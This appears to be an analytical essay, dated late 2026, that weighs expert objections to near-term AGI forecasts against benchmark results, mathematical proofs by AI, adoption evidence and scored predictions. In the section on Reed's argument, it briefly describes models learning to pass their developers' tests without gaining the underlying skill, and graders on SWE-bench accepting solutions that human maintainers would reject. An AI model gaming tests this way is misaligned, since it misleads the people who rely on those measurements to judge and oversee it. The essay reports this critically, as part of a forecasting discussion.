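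Astra scored 62.7% in a standard setup where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed older material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model had passed the first level, Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The low scores of early 2026 therefore understated how well models learn, because some of the failures happened when models lost their earlier reasoning.

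Smaller systems improved too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year. Yi-Chia Chen's winning system used open-source AI without internet access, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test, which fits Chollet's remark that pretraining alone had plateaued.

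Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet called progress twice as fast as he had expected and moved his date for AGI earlier. The claim that language models cannot learn an unfamiliar task efficiently is now false for small, closed worlds. A narrower version has not been refuted, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic and the count of actions excludes the data used to train the model. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Kamradt said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

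An AI that learned an unfamiliar profession with about as much practice as a person needs would refute what remains of the claim that present methods lack something essential. A successor to ARC-AGI-3 with longer and messier tasks would be a more practical test. If models still scored near zero on it at the end of 2028, that would count heavily against a 2027–2028 forecast. A ten-year forecast would be in serious doubt only if models kept failing such tests into the 2030s, and so far they have learned to pass them quickly.

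### Reliable reasoning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks they cannot reason reliably because they learn statistical patterns and don't dependably apply rules. He proposes combining them with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. When METR estimated a time horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the figure requires only 50% success and that nobody had data at 95% or 99%.

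The curve that METR fits gives a rough idea of how much unreliability matters. A model's 80% horizon is typically a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the curve also holds at higher success rates, which nobody has shown, a model with that ratio and a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a horizon of about half an hour at 95% and under five minutes at 99%. Extending the 99% horizon to a full working day would take almost seven doublings, which is about two years if horizons double every 3.5 months and nearly four years if they double every seven. At the slower pace, unreliability could refute a 2027–2028 forecast while barely weakening a ten-year one.

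Errors have become less common but are far from rare. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured a fall in the hallucination rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own tests showed a fall from 12.2% to 4.2%, so the two sets of figures evidently measure different things. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports both sets and adds that Astra did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

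Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger models. Mathematics supports this view, since a proof checker rejects every invalid step and so lets a model that makes many mistakes still produce a flawless proof. But such tools also weaken the objection that models are too unreliable for AGI, because companies can sell the model and its tools together. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job only 36% of the time. If it catches and repairs four-fifths of its mistakes, that rises to 82%.

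Marcus's claim therefore holds for a language model working alone but is weaker for a model with tools. The question could be settled by measuring the length of tasks a model can complete with 99% reliability, on work that no software can check. If that horizon reached a working day, the objection would fail. If it were still minutes at the end of 2028, while the 50% horizon had grown to months, Marcus would have been right about the most important obstacle for forecasts of AGI by that date. The same gap in the mid-2030s would be strong evidence against a ten-year forecast.

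### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that text contains too little information about the world. He thinks an intelligent system needs an internal model, learned largely from the senses, that predicts what will happen next and what its own actions will change. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* recounts an interview in which he ruled out reaching human-level AI just by scaling language models. A typical model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. He said a four-year-old has taken in more raw data than that through sight and touch.

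The arithmetic behind the comparison is plausible. At three bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens come to about 90 trillion bytes. A child who has been awake for 16,000 hours would match that by taking in 1.6 megabytes a second. But most of what the eyes take in each second repeats the second before, so bytes are a poor measure of what a child can learn from them. People born blind receive far less visual data and still develop general intelligence. The argument shows that children have a rich source of data that text-only models lack, but not that cognitive work requires it.

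Robots have begun to do useful work in orderly places. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This is an advance, but a production line varies much less than a home, and one failure in 25 is a lot for a factory. It is also weak evidence about what can be learned from text alone, since a robot needs images and records of movement. The result does not refute LeCun's claim about physical understanding.

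LeCun's argument would fail if a robot could enter an unfamiliar workshop and become useful after a day's practice. Continued failure by robots would matter less to AGI forecasts than his argument implies, because the term covers cognitive work. Clumsy robots at the end of 2028 would therefore be weak evidence against a 2027–2028 forecast. If AI in the mid-2030s still couldn't plan a building site or diagnose a faulty machine, that would count against a ten-year forecast, because such work requires thinking as much as manual skill.

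### New concepts

LeCun also described language models as systems with gigantic memory and retrieval that do not invent new solutions. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment, has made a more careful version of this argument. He accepts that models combine concepts in new ways, but thinks their concepts come mostly from the training data and stay fixed, whereas people reshape a concept when it doesn't fit a new situation. In his view, more training slowly adds concepts without giving models the ability to create them.

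Benson-Tilsen also thinks that building AGI will take new ideas about intelligence, and that adding more chips won't provide them. He put the chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%, and his median estimate for its arrival was around 2075. By AGI he meant a system that transforms the world as humanity has, by developing new ways to figure things out, which is a higher bar than matching skilled workers.

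Mathematics is a good test of whether present methods lack something essential, because a proof of an open problem can't have been in the training data. Three results from autumn 2026 are relevant in different ways.

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. Simple methods take a number of steps that grows with the square of the list's length, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could do substantially better. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, where the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska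 Williams simplified and strengthened. The practical gain is tiny, since the smaller exponent saves less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers. But the proof is very strong evidence that the model can produce new ideas, because a system that only retrieved what was in the literature would have repeated the assumption that no such improvement was possible.

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is more ambiguous evidence. It shows that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the earlier human work it rests on had not received proper credit. Extending a human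 research programme to a result that had defeated its founders is a great achievement, but this kind of achievement is compatible with Benson-Tilsen's argument.

On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result is proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean can confirm that the argument is valid, but topologists will have to judge whether it contains a new idea or an ingenious combination of known ones, and they have had almost no time to do so.

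Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has used Claude to cut its Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Good concepts make proofs shorter, so a reduction that large could mean that Claude found some, but it could also have come from deleting repetition.

These results refute LeCun's claim that language models don't invent solutions, but they only narrow Benson-Tilsen's claim. He had already argued that when a model does something impressive, people should think better of the model but also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had believed. That is a fair point, but people could use it to dismiss any achievement, so his claim needs a test agreed on beforehand. One possible test is whether mathematicians adopt a concept that originated with an AI and use it on other problems, as they did with the groups Galois used to study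 equations. One clear case would refute his claim, while hundreds more proofs without such a case would support it.

If AI systems produced few or no new concepts through 2028, that would be moderate evidence against forecasts that depend on AI inventing its own successors, as most forecasts of AGI in 2027–2028 do. It would be weaker evidence against AGI within ten years, because human researchers could supply the missing ideas and most skilled work doesn't require new concepts.

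### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), holds that intelligence consists largely of learning continually from one's own experience. Patel interviewed him in 2025 and summarized his position in *Richard Sutton* as the view that language models can't learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will remove the need for a new architecture, which would make a separate training phase unnecessary.

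Companies freeze their models for two reasons. Training a network on new material changes the weights that hold its old skills, so it can lose them, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Networks that train for a long time also tend to lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton's group developed continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. He and Khurram Javed co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn this way. They reason that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so anything an agent learns in advance will be an approximation it has to keep correcting.

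Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. According to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge*, he also told an audience in Singapore that the world would one day regard them as a "momentary fixation". These views don't make him a pessimist about AGI, because if Oak Lab's methods work at scale, he will have been right about what language models lacked and AGI could still arrive within ten years.

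Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, reached a similar view by trying to use the models. Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the results five out of ten. A human assistant might have started no better but would have improved with feedback. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also argued that the companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments for web browsers and spreadsheets, which would be wasted effort if they were close to an AI that could pick up such skills at work. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because even a company with such an AI might prefer to teach it a common skill once and copy it to every customer.

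By November 2026 Patel had changed his mind about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz counts him among the people who shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. His shift is a reason to doubt that current models' inability to learn on the job will delay AGI for long, but it does not suggest that anyone has solved the problem.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are more direct evidence. Within a single game, Astra explored, formed a theory and improved its play without any change to its weights. Better memory accounted for much of its final score. A model that can keep good notes for months may learn a great deal this way, but notes are better suited to facts than to skills such as playing the violin. Sutton's description of today's models is still accurate, but the consequences he draws from it are now less certain.

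Even spectacular success in mathematics doesn't settle this dispute. A mathematical problem is fully stated at the start and doesn't change while the model works. A computer can check the answer, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts and then run a thousand fresh copies, none of which needs any record of earlier work. Most jobs lack these features. A new employee learns over half a year which client dislikes surprises and which of the firm's figures nobody trusts. Feedback arrives late, if at all, and a mistake may be impossible to undo. The mathematical results would have been about as likely whether or not anyone had solved continual learning, so they are little evidence that someone has.

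An employer could run a better test by putting one AI system in a job for six months, letting it keep any notes or weight changes but not replacing the underlying model. The employer would then compare the system's work in the last month with the work of a fresh copy and with the progress of a human recruit. If the system had improved as much as the recruit, the objection would be refuted, whether the learning took place in weights or in notes.

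If, at the end of 2028, such systems still stopped improving after the first few weeks, AGI would almost certainly not have arrived, because so much skilled work depends on experience. A superhuman AI researcher might still have arrived, because companies can retrain their own models often and many results in AI research can be scored quickly. Kokotajlo guesses that the problem will be solved in 2029 or 2030, which is consistent with that outcome. A ten-year forecast could still be right if the problem remained unsolved in 2028, but it would be hard to defend if the problem remained unsolved in 2034, after Oak Lab and much richer companies had spent years on it.

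## The case that automating AI research will not quickly yield general intelligence

A company could hand all its AI research to AI and still have no system that can run a hospital or negotiate a merger. Some people who accept that AI is advancing fast at coding and research expect a long wait between automating AI research and building such a system. Many of them think that most skills take practice, which AI can get only by working in the world, and this would delay AGI itself. Others think that laws, habits and organisations will hold back AI's effects for decades, however capable the models become. On this view, AGI could arrive on schedule and change little for years.

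### The step from AI research to other work

Lifland and colleagues expect general intelligence to follow soon after AI research is automated. They give roughly even odds that a superhuman AI researcher and AI that outperforms top experts will both arrive by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz gives the usual reason, that a company would use its automated researchers to build better AI, and so would soon have AI that is better at everything else.

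Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance. If the AI researcher has to come first, the forecaster must think that, once it arrives, top-expert-dominating AI has a 0.5/0.7 = 71% chance of following by the end of the year. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would forecast 7% instead of 50%. The disagreement matters much less in a ten-year forecast. If the AI researcher arrived in 2027 and getting from one to the other took five years rather than a few months, top-expert-dominating AI would still arrive in 2032.

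METR's report on Anthropic contains no evidence about whether automating AI research would quickly yield general intelligence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied progress towards automating AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt that such automation would lead to general ability. If the report raised someone's chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 30% to 70%, but they still gave the next step a 10% chance, their forecast for top-expert-dominating AI would rise only from 3% to 7%. Tadepalli also disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear right answers would hold AI back, but admits to not having thought the question through. The gap in METR's evidence removes one reason to expect general intelligence soon after AI research is automated,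 but it isn't a reason to expect a long delay.

### Skills that need practice

Reed's explanation, in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), is that AI becomes good at whatever it gets to practise, and that AI companies lack the means to let it practise most things. He cites Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. Its engineers typically spend a week on an environment to correct one observed failure in a leading model. Like Patel, Reed takes such piecemeal work as a sign that training on one skill doesn't easily improve others.

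Coding is an exception because the internet contains actual programs and the changes people made to them, while for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed gives the example of Dominion, a strategy card game. Claude learned from what people wrote about the game, so it can write convincing advice but isn't a strong player. Nobody has published millions of complete records of negotiations or of companies raising money either, and an algorithm that learns more from each example can't help where there are no examples.

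An isolated laboratory would also struggle to tell whether its models were improving. It would have to judge whether a new model was a better manager than the last by using tests it had written itself, and the model might learn to pass those tests without learning to manage. Reed notes that this happens even in coding, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark. He argues that continual learning presents a similar problem, because researchers can't choose between two learning algorithms without a varied set of real problems to try them on.

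Reed's most speculative argument is that some of the necessary data doesn't exist until somebody acts. Customers reveal what they want by buying or not buying, so an AI couldn't learn from a simulation which product will sell. This limits superintelligence, but it is a weak argument against AGI, because human managers don't know which product will sell either.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett go further than Reed, arguing that research is unlikely to be among the first jobs AI takes over. A researcher has to operate software, coordinate with colleagues and keep a long project on course. They argue that by the time AI can do all that, it will already have automated much routine work, so the public should see several disruptive waves of job losses before any explosion in science or technology. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil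 (2025) estimated that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

Erdil and Barnett founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu to build the practice environments they think AI lacks. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Erdil and Besiroglu expected automating all computer work to take 20 to 30 years, while Barnett expected 10 to 20. Erdil's timeline has probably shortened since. In November 2026 he gave AI about a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029, though 19 months earlier he had given a less demanding milestone only a 30% chance within ten years.

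### Capability, product and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw on the history of technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" covers inventions as important as electricity. They argue that new AI methods, the products built on them and people's adoption of those products advance at different speeds, so the economic effects will take decades.

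People who make this case cite electricity as their main precedent. Narayanan (2026) writes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged whole factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan divides AI's path into four stages: capabilities, products, early adoption and structural adaptation. He thinks structural adaptation has barely begun, even among software engineers, who took up AI early.

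Software also shows why a large gain on one task can produce a small gain overall. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, integrating it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and changed nothing else, a project would still take two-thirds as long as before, so the engineer would be only 1.5 times as productive.

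Narayanan treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which implies another. He takes self-improvement seriously but expects it to help most with things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity. He calls his explanation for this a set of hypotheses. His view of the economy doesn't depend on this prediction about capability. He agrees that today's models are already AGI in the sense that they could transform the economy, given a couple of decades for people to adapt.

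This makes the view hard to test with news about models. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay rose after the disappointing release of GPT-5. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called this reaction strange, because one product shouldn't change anyone's opinion of AI's long-term course. They were right, but for the same reason an impressive release can't refute their view, and evidence that could refute it would have to come from workplaces.

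### What more intelligence would do for a new drug

Drug development shows how the two arguments differ. Some of the steps below are mostly thinking, while others involve waiting for something to happen.

| Step | What better AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule | Reading, forming hypotheses, designing candidates | Laboratory experiments to check the biology |
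| Tests on cells and animals | Planning the tests and analysing the results | Growing cells, watching animals for harm |
| Trials in people | Designing trials, finding volunteers, dropping poor candidates earlier | Watching patients until benefits and side effects appear |
| Approval | Preparing and checking the application | The regulator's decision |
| Use | Planning production | Building factories, persuading doctors and insurers |

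Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Suppose a drug takes four years of research and ten of trials. AI that did the research ten times as fast would cut the total from 14 years to 10.4. AI could help more by choosing better candidates. If three in ten drugs that entered trials succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs, but each would still take a decade to test. Regulators could accept shorter trials, though they would first want evidence that early signs predict later health.

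Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks of medical scientists from a US occupational survey and judged that only six, including writing articles and applying for grants, require nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. But they excluded several tasks that are largely mental, such as planning and directing studies, and a system could be AGI without being able to handle toxic samples. The count shows that AI would struggle to replace a whole laboratory, which is harder than matching the laboratory's cognitive work.

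Human drug developers also have to wait for clinical trials. If AI did every desk job at a drug company as well as the best staff by the end of 2028, a forecast of AGI by that date would have been right for this industry, even if the AI's first drug didn't reach patients until 2039.

Slow drug trials delay AGI only if AI has to learn from their results. An experienced drug developer has seen promising drugs fail and knows which animal results to distrust. Companies keep most of the relevant records private, and new trials take years to produce results. If AI can't learn that judgement from existing records, slow trials will hold back its abilities as well as delay the treatments it develops.

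### How AI could get the experience

The usual reply is that people learn such judgement from few examples. A drug developer might follow 20 drugs from start to finish in a career, so an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need millions of examples. Patel makes a similar point about robots. People quickly learn to do useful work with today's robot hardware by remote control, so robots mainly lack a good way to learn. Those who expect AGI soon answer that automated researchers would find a good learning algorithm. This is a reasonable hope, since so many researchers working at once could try far more ideas. But it assumes they could recognise a good algorithm when they had one, and Reed doubts they could without real problems to test it on.

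AI has recently become better at learning from little data, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But the games in that benchmark respond to every move immediately, while it may take years to learn whether a drug trial or a new hire was a good decision.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow rapid self-improvement but not stop it. According to Forethought's newsletter version, self-improvement depends on better data rather than more of it. Companies now get good data from human experts, who can't show an AI how to surpass them. Above the human level, AI would have to produce its own data, for example by thinking about a problem for longer and training on the improved answer. This works well where the improvement can be verified, but Reed's difficulty remains where it can't. The difficulty is smaller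 for AGI than for superintelligence, because experts can still judge work up to the human level.

AI may also need less practice to learn each new skill as it learns more of them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog suggests that by the thousandth task, an AI could draw on what it learned from the first 999. In the meantime, simulated offices with their own email and colleagues could supply routine experience. Mechanize is building these, but its *How to fully automate software engineering* warned in 2025 that a lack of realistic environments would soon hold back training. It added that developers need ways to grade whether an AI's code will be easy to maintain, not just whether it runs.

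Companies could also put AI to work and learn from the results. If 10,000 copies of a model each spent a year in a job, they would accumulate as much experience as 250 people do in 40-year careers, provided the employers shared the records. Lifland and colleagues consulted Davidson's model of a software-only singularity, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes him as saying that "the market economy will find a way." In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI often has to learn unusual cases inside real organisations, and that this takes time. He also largely agrees that people may not want a system to learn by making mistakes on them.

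Reed also expects superintelligence to come through wide deployment, over years of work in the economy, rather than from a sealed data centre. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that general ability would follow a superhuman AI researcher within months, but a much weaker reason to doubt AGI within ten years. The need for experience in the wider economy may not much delay the superhuman AI researcher itself. Reed told Transformer that AI research also consists of skills that take experience, but that it is the one profession in which AI companies own all the records.

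### Telling slow adoption from slow capability

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the claims that AI will soon improve itself, that superintelligence will quickly follow and that the world will change very soon afterwards. Forecasters often leave unclear which of these they are predicting. Early in 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Faster, Please!'s *AI’s superintelligence gamble* asks whether he meant that AI would be able to do the tasks or that businesses would actually have it do them. If he meant actual use, anyone can check the prediction by the autumn of 2027, but if he meant ability, finding people still doing those tasks then would be little evidence against it.

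A good way to tell a lack of capability from a barrier to adoption is to imagine a skilled person in the AI's place, with the same access, authority and time to learn the job. If the person would succeed where the AI fails, the AI lacks capability. If the person would fail too, perhaps because the law requires a licence or because neither can access the computer that holds the files, the obstacle is adoption. By this test, some of the barriers to adoption that Narayanan lists are gaps in capability. One example is a profession's unwritten knowledge, which a new employee picks up and an AI may not.

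Unreliability can also slow adoption. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case an employer can safely give it those. But if it fails unpredictably on any task, an employer who declines to use it is responding sensibly to a defect, and a forecaster can't dismiss the resulting slow adoption as caution or red tape.

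### Testing whether skill transfers

The cleanest test of Reed's argument would use a field for which no AI company has bought data or built practice tasks, such as the inheritance law of a small country. Practising lawyers would grade work by successive models and by human colleagues without knowing which was which. Reed would be wrong if the models rose to expert level within months of a superhuman AI researcher's arrival, and right if they improved only in professions whose records their developer had bought. Medicine and management would need the same test, because law is unusually close to pure text.

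If a superhuman AI researcher existed for a year and its successors still improved only in areas where the company had bought data, a 2027–2028 forecast of AGI would become much less plausible, because companies would have little time left to cover nearly every profession. A ten-year forecast would be weakened much less, because companies could work through the professions one by one. Its plausibility would depend on how many they covered each year. Outsiders would need an auditor inside the company, as METR had at Anthropic, to confirm what it had trained on.

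Running a small business is a rougher test, but outsiders can watch it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a real cafe and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If such managers matched competent people over a full year by the end of 2028, without special training, that would be good evidence that skills transfer. A single failed cafe would be weak evidence against it, since many human owners fail too.

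Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate ordinary office work before it fully automates AI research. Their view would be refuted if a company relied entirely on AI to do its research while ordinary office work still needed people. METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic already counts against their view, but only weakly while Tadepalli and others dispute what caused the acceleration. The evidence doesn't count against Reed, who expects AI to take over AI research first.

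### Employment and productivity

Employment is a poor measure of AI's capability in the short run. Narayanan says that AI came close to matching human translators nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. The number of radiologists has grown, although Geoffrey Hinton predicted about ten years ago that they would nearly disappear within five years. When work becomes cheaper, demand for it can grow. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at companies that attributed layoffs of software engineers to AI and found that every one was under financial pressure for other reasons.

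A reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed betting on whether employment in knowledge-based fields would fall 5% by the end of 2027, to test Alexander's estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by then. The reader reasoned that replacing half of all jobs over ten years means replacing 5% a year. But if AGI arrived in December 2027, employers would have no time to replace anyone before the bet ended, so Alexander could lose even though AGI had arrived.

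A large fall in employment would be much more informative than no fall. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and thinks employment at that date has an 85% chance of being normal if AGI has arrived and a 95% chance if it hasn't. Normal employment would lower their forecast only to 47%. If they give a sharp fall caused by AI a 10% chance with AGI and a 2% chance without it, such a fall would raise their forecast to 83%. Normal employment in 2028 would be almost no evidence for or against a ten-year forecast.

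Productivity figures have the same weakness. The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) recalls Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. It also describes what it calls the first representative international study of AI's effects on firms, which Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and other economists published in February 2026, using surveys sponsored by central banks in four countries. If the economists repeated the surveys at the end of 2028 and in 2032, they could ask firms that gained nothing whether the AI had failed at the work or the firms had never reorganised the work around it. Of these two explanations, only widespread failure of the AI would count against forecasts of capability.

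Economic forecasts diverge by the early 2030s. *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, has real GDP growing by 50% in 2032 and employment eventually falling to 12%, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, even though its plan delays superintelligence until 2040. By contrast, *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median date for US growth above 5% as 2055 to 2060, at least ten years after the date he estimated in 2025 for the full automation of remote work. If AI matched skilled professionals by the end of 2028 but the US economy grew by only 3% in 2032, *AI 2040* would be badly wrong about the economy, but the forecast of AGI by 2028 would still have come true.

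## Tests written down in advance, and how they came out

Forecasters who trust the trends and people who don't have both written down what they expect, often with dates. Enough of those dates have passed to compare their expectations with what happened.

### Newman's nine indicators

Around the start of 2025, Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described the fastest and slowest routes to AGI that he could argue for and listed the differences between them that an outsider could observe. He defined AGI as AI that could cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, a higher bar than matching skilled humans at cognitive work. If AGI was only a few years away, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

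| Indicator | What Newman wanted to see | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Another major advance in 2025, and gains on questions without a right answer | Met in mathematics and code, weaker elsewhere |
| Work outside the chat window | For example, drafting a marketing campaign from a company's own files | Partly met |
| Robustness | Fewer silly mistakes, more resistance to trickery | Partly met |
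| Agents | Widespread use, with plans that hold together for hours | Partly met |
| Long tasks | People finding it worthwhile to hand over longer and longer tasks | Met in software |
| Beyond early adopters | AI that adapts to a job as a new employee would | Not met |
| Larger models | A model that improves on many fronts at once, preferably by the end of 2025 | Met, probably late |
| Spending | Geometric growth in spending on data centres | Met |
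| Breakthroughs | One a year as important as the first reasoning models | Doubtful |

Newman attached few numbers to his list, so two fair-minded people could score it differently. AI has done best where a computer can check the answer. Todd reports that the top score on FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks Newman named, had reached 94% by September 2026. AI's writing lags behind, and in August Cotra still called it poor in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

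Agents have done less well at office work. Researchers at Berkeley built an exam from professionals' real assignments to test the claim that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. Agents completed about one assignment in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Meta abandoned a plan to reorganise around agents, which would have cut some teams by 60%, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). But the same digest reports strong spending on chips. In August Amazon tripled an order for Nvidia's chips to three million, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue passed $96 billion.

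The breakthrough indicator is the hardest to score. Newman especially wanted to see AI that learns continuously and AI that keeps its own notes. Notes have helped a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's puzzle-game results showed, but continual learning remains unsolved. Newman also allowed that a breakthrough might come from small improvements crossing a threshold, with no new technique, which makes it very hard to show that this indicator has not been met.

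About four of the nine have come true, at least for software and mathematics. That falls short of "more or less all", so by Newman's rule it is evidence against a 2027–2028 forecast. The evidence is only moderate, because he thought AI's superhuman strengths might make up for one or two weaknesses, and he did not treat regulation or vested interests as evidence of slow technical progress. Even if all nine had come true, they would have given little support to AGI in 2027, since he had trouble imagining AGI in less than four years.

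His slow scenario has fared worse. In that scenario, reasoning models turn out to be unreliable even on well-defined problems, and tasks that take people more than a few hours are especially difficult for them. Both expectations now look wrong for software, which makes a ten-year forecast more plausible than when he wrote.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd's October 2026 scoring covers Todd's own forecasts and those of superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events), AI researchers and company leaders. Many of the numbers come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

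| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
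| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to err on the optimistic side, and Todd thinks it would have worked well to read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

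Todd blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace about midway between the old one and the new one. Percentages also mislead people about the size of a gain. On the S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its score, raising the score from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as raising it from 10% to 20%.

Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and so has some interest in finding that doubters underestimated the pace of progress. But most of these outcomes are easy to check, and Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

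Anyone who put AGI in the 2040s because they expected three-hour horizons at the end of 2026 should now move that date earlier. The same results are weaker evidence for a 2027–2028 forecast, which already assumed fast progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Revenue, however, is ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

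Cotra's forecast failed even faster. In mid-January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, and gave a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. The leading model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The average pace since 2019 would have raised that horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours in case the trend had steepened.

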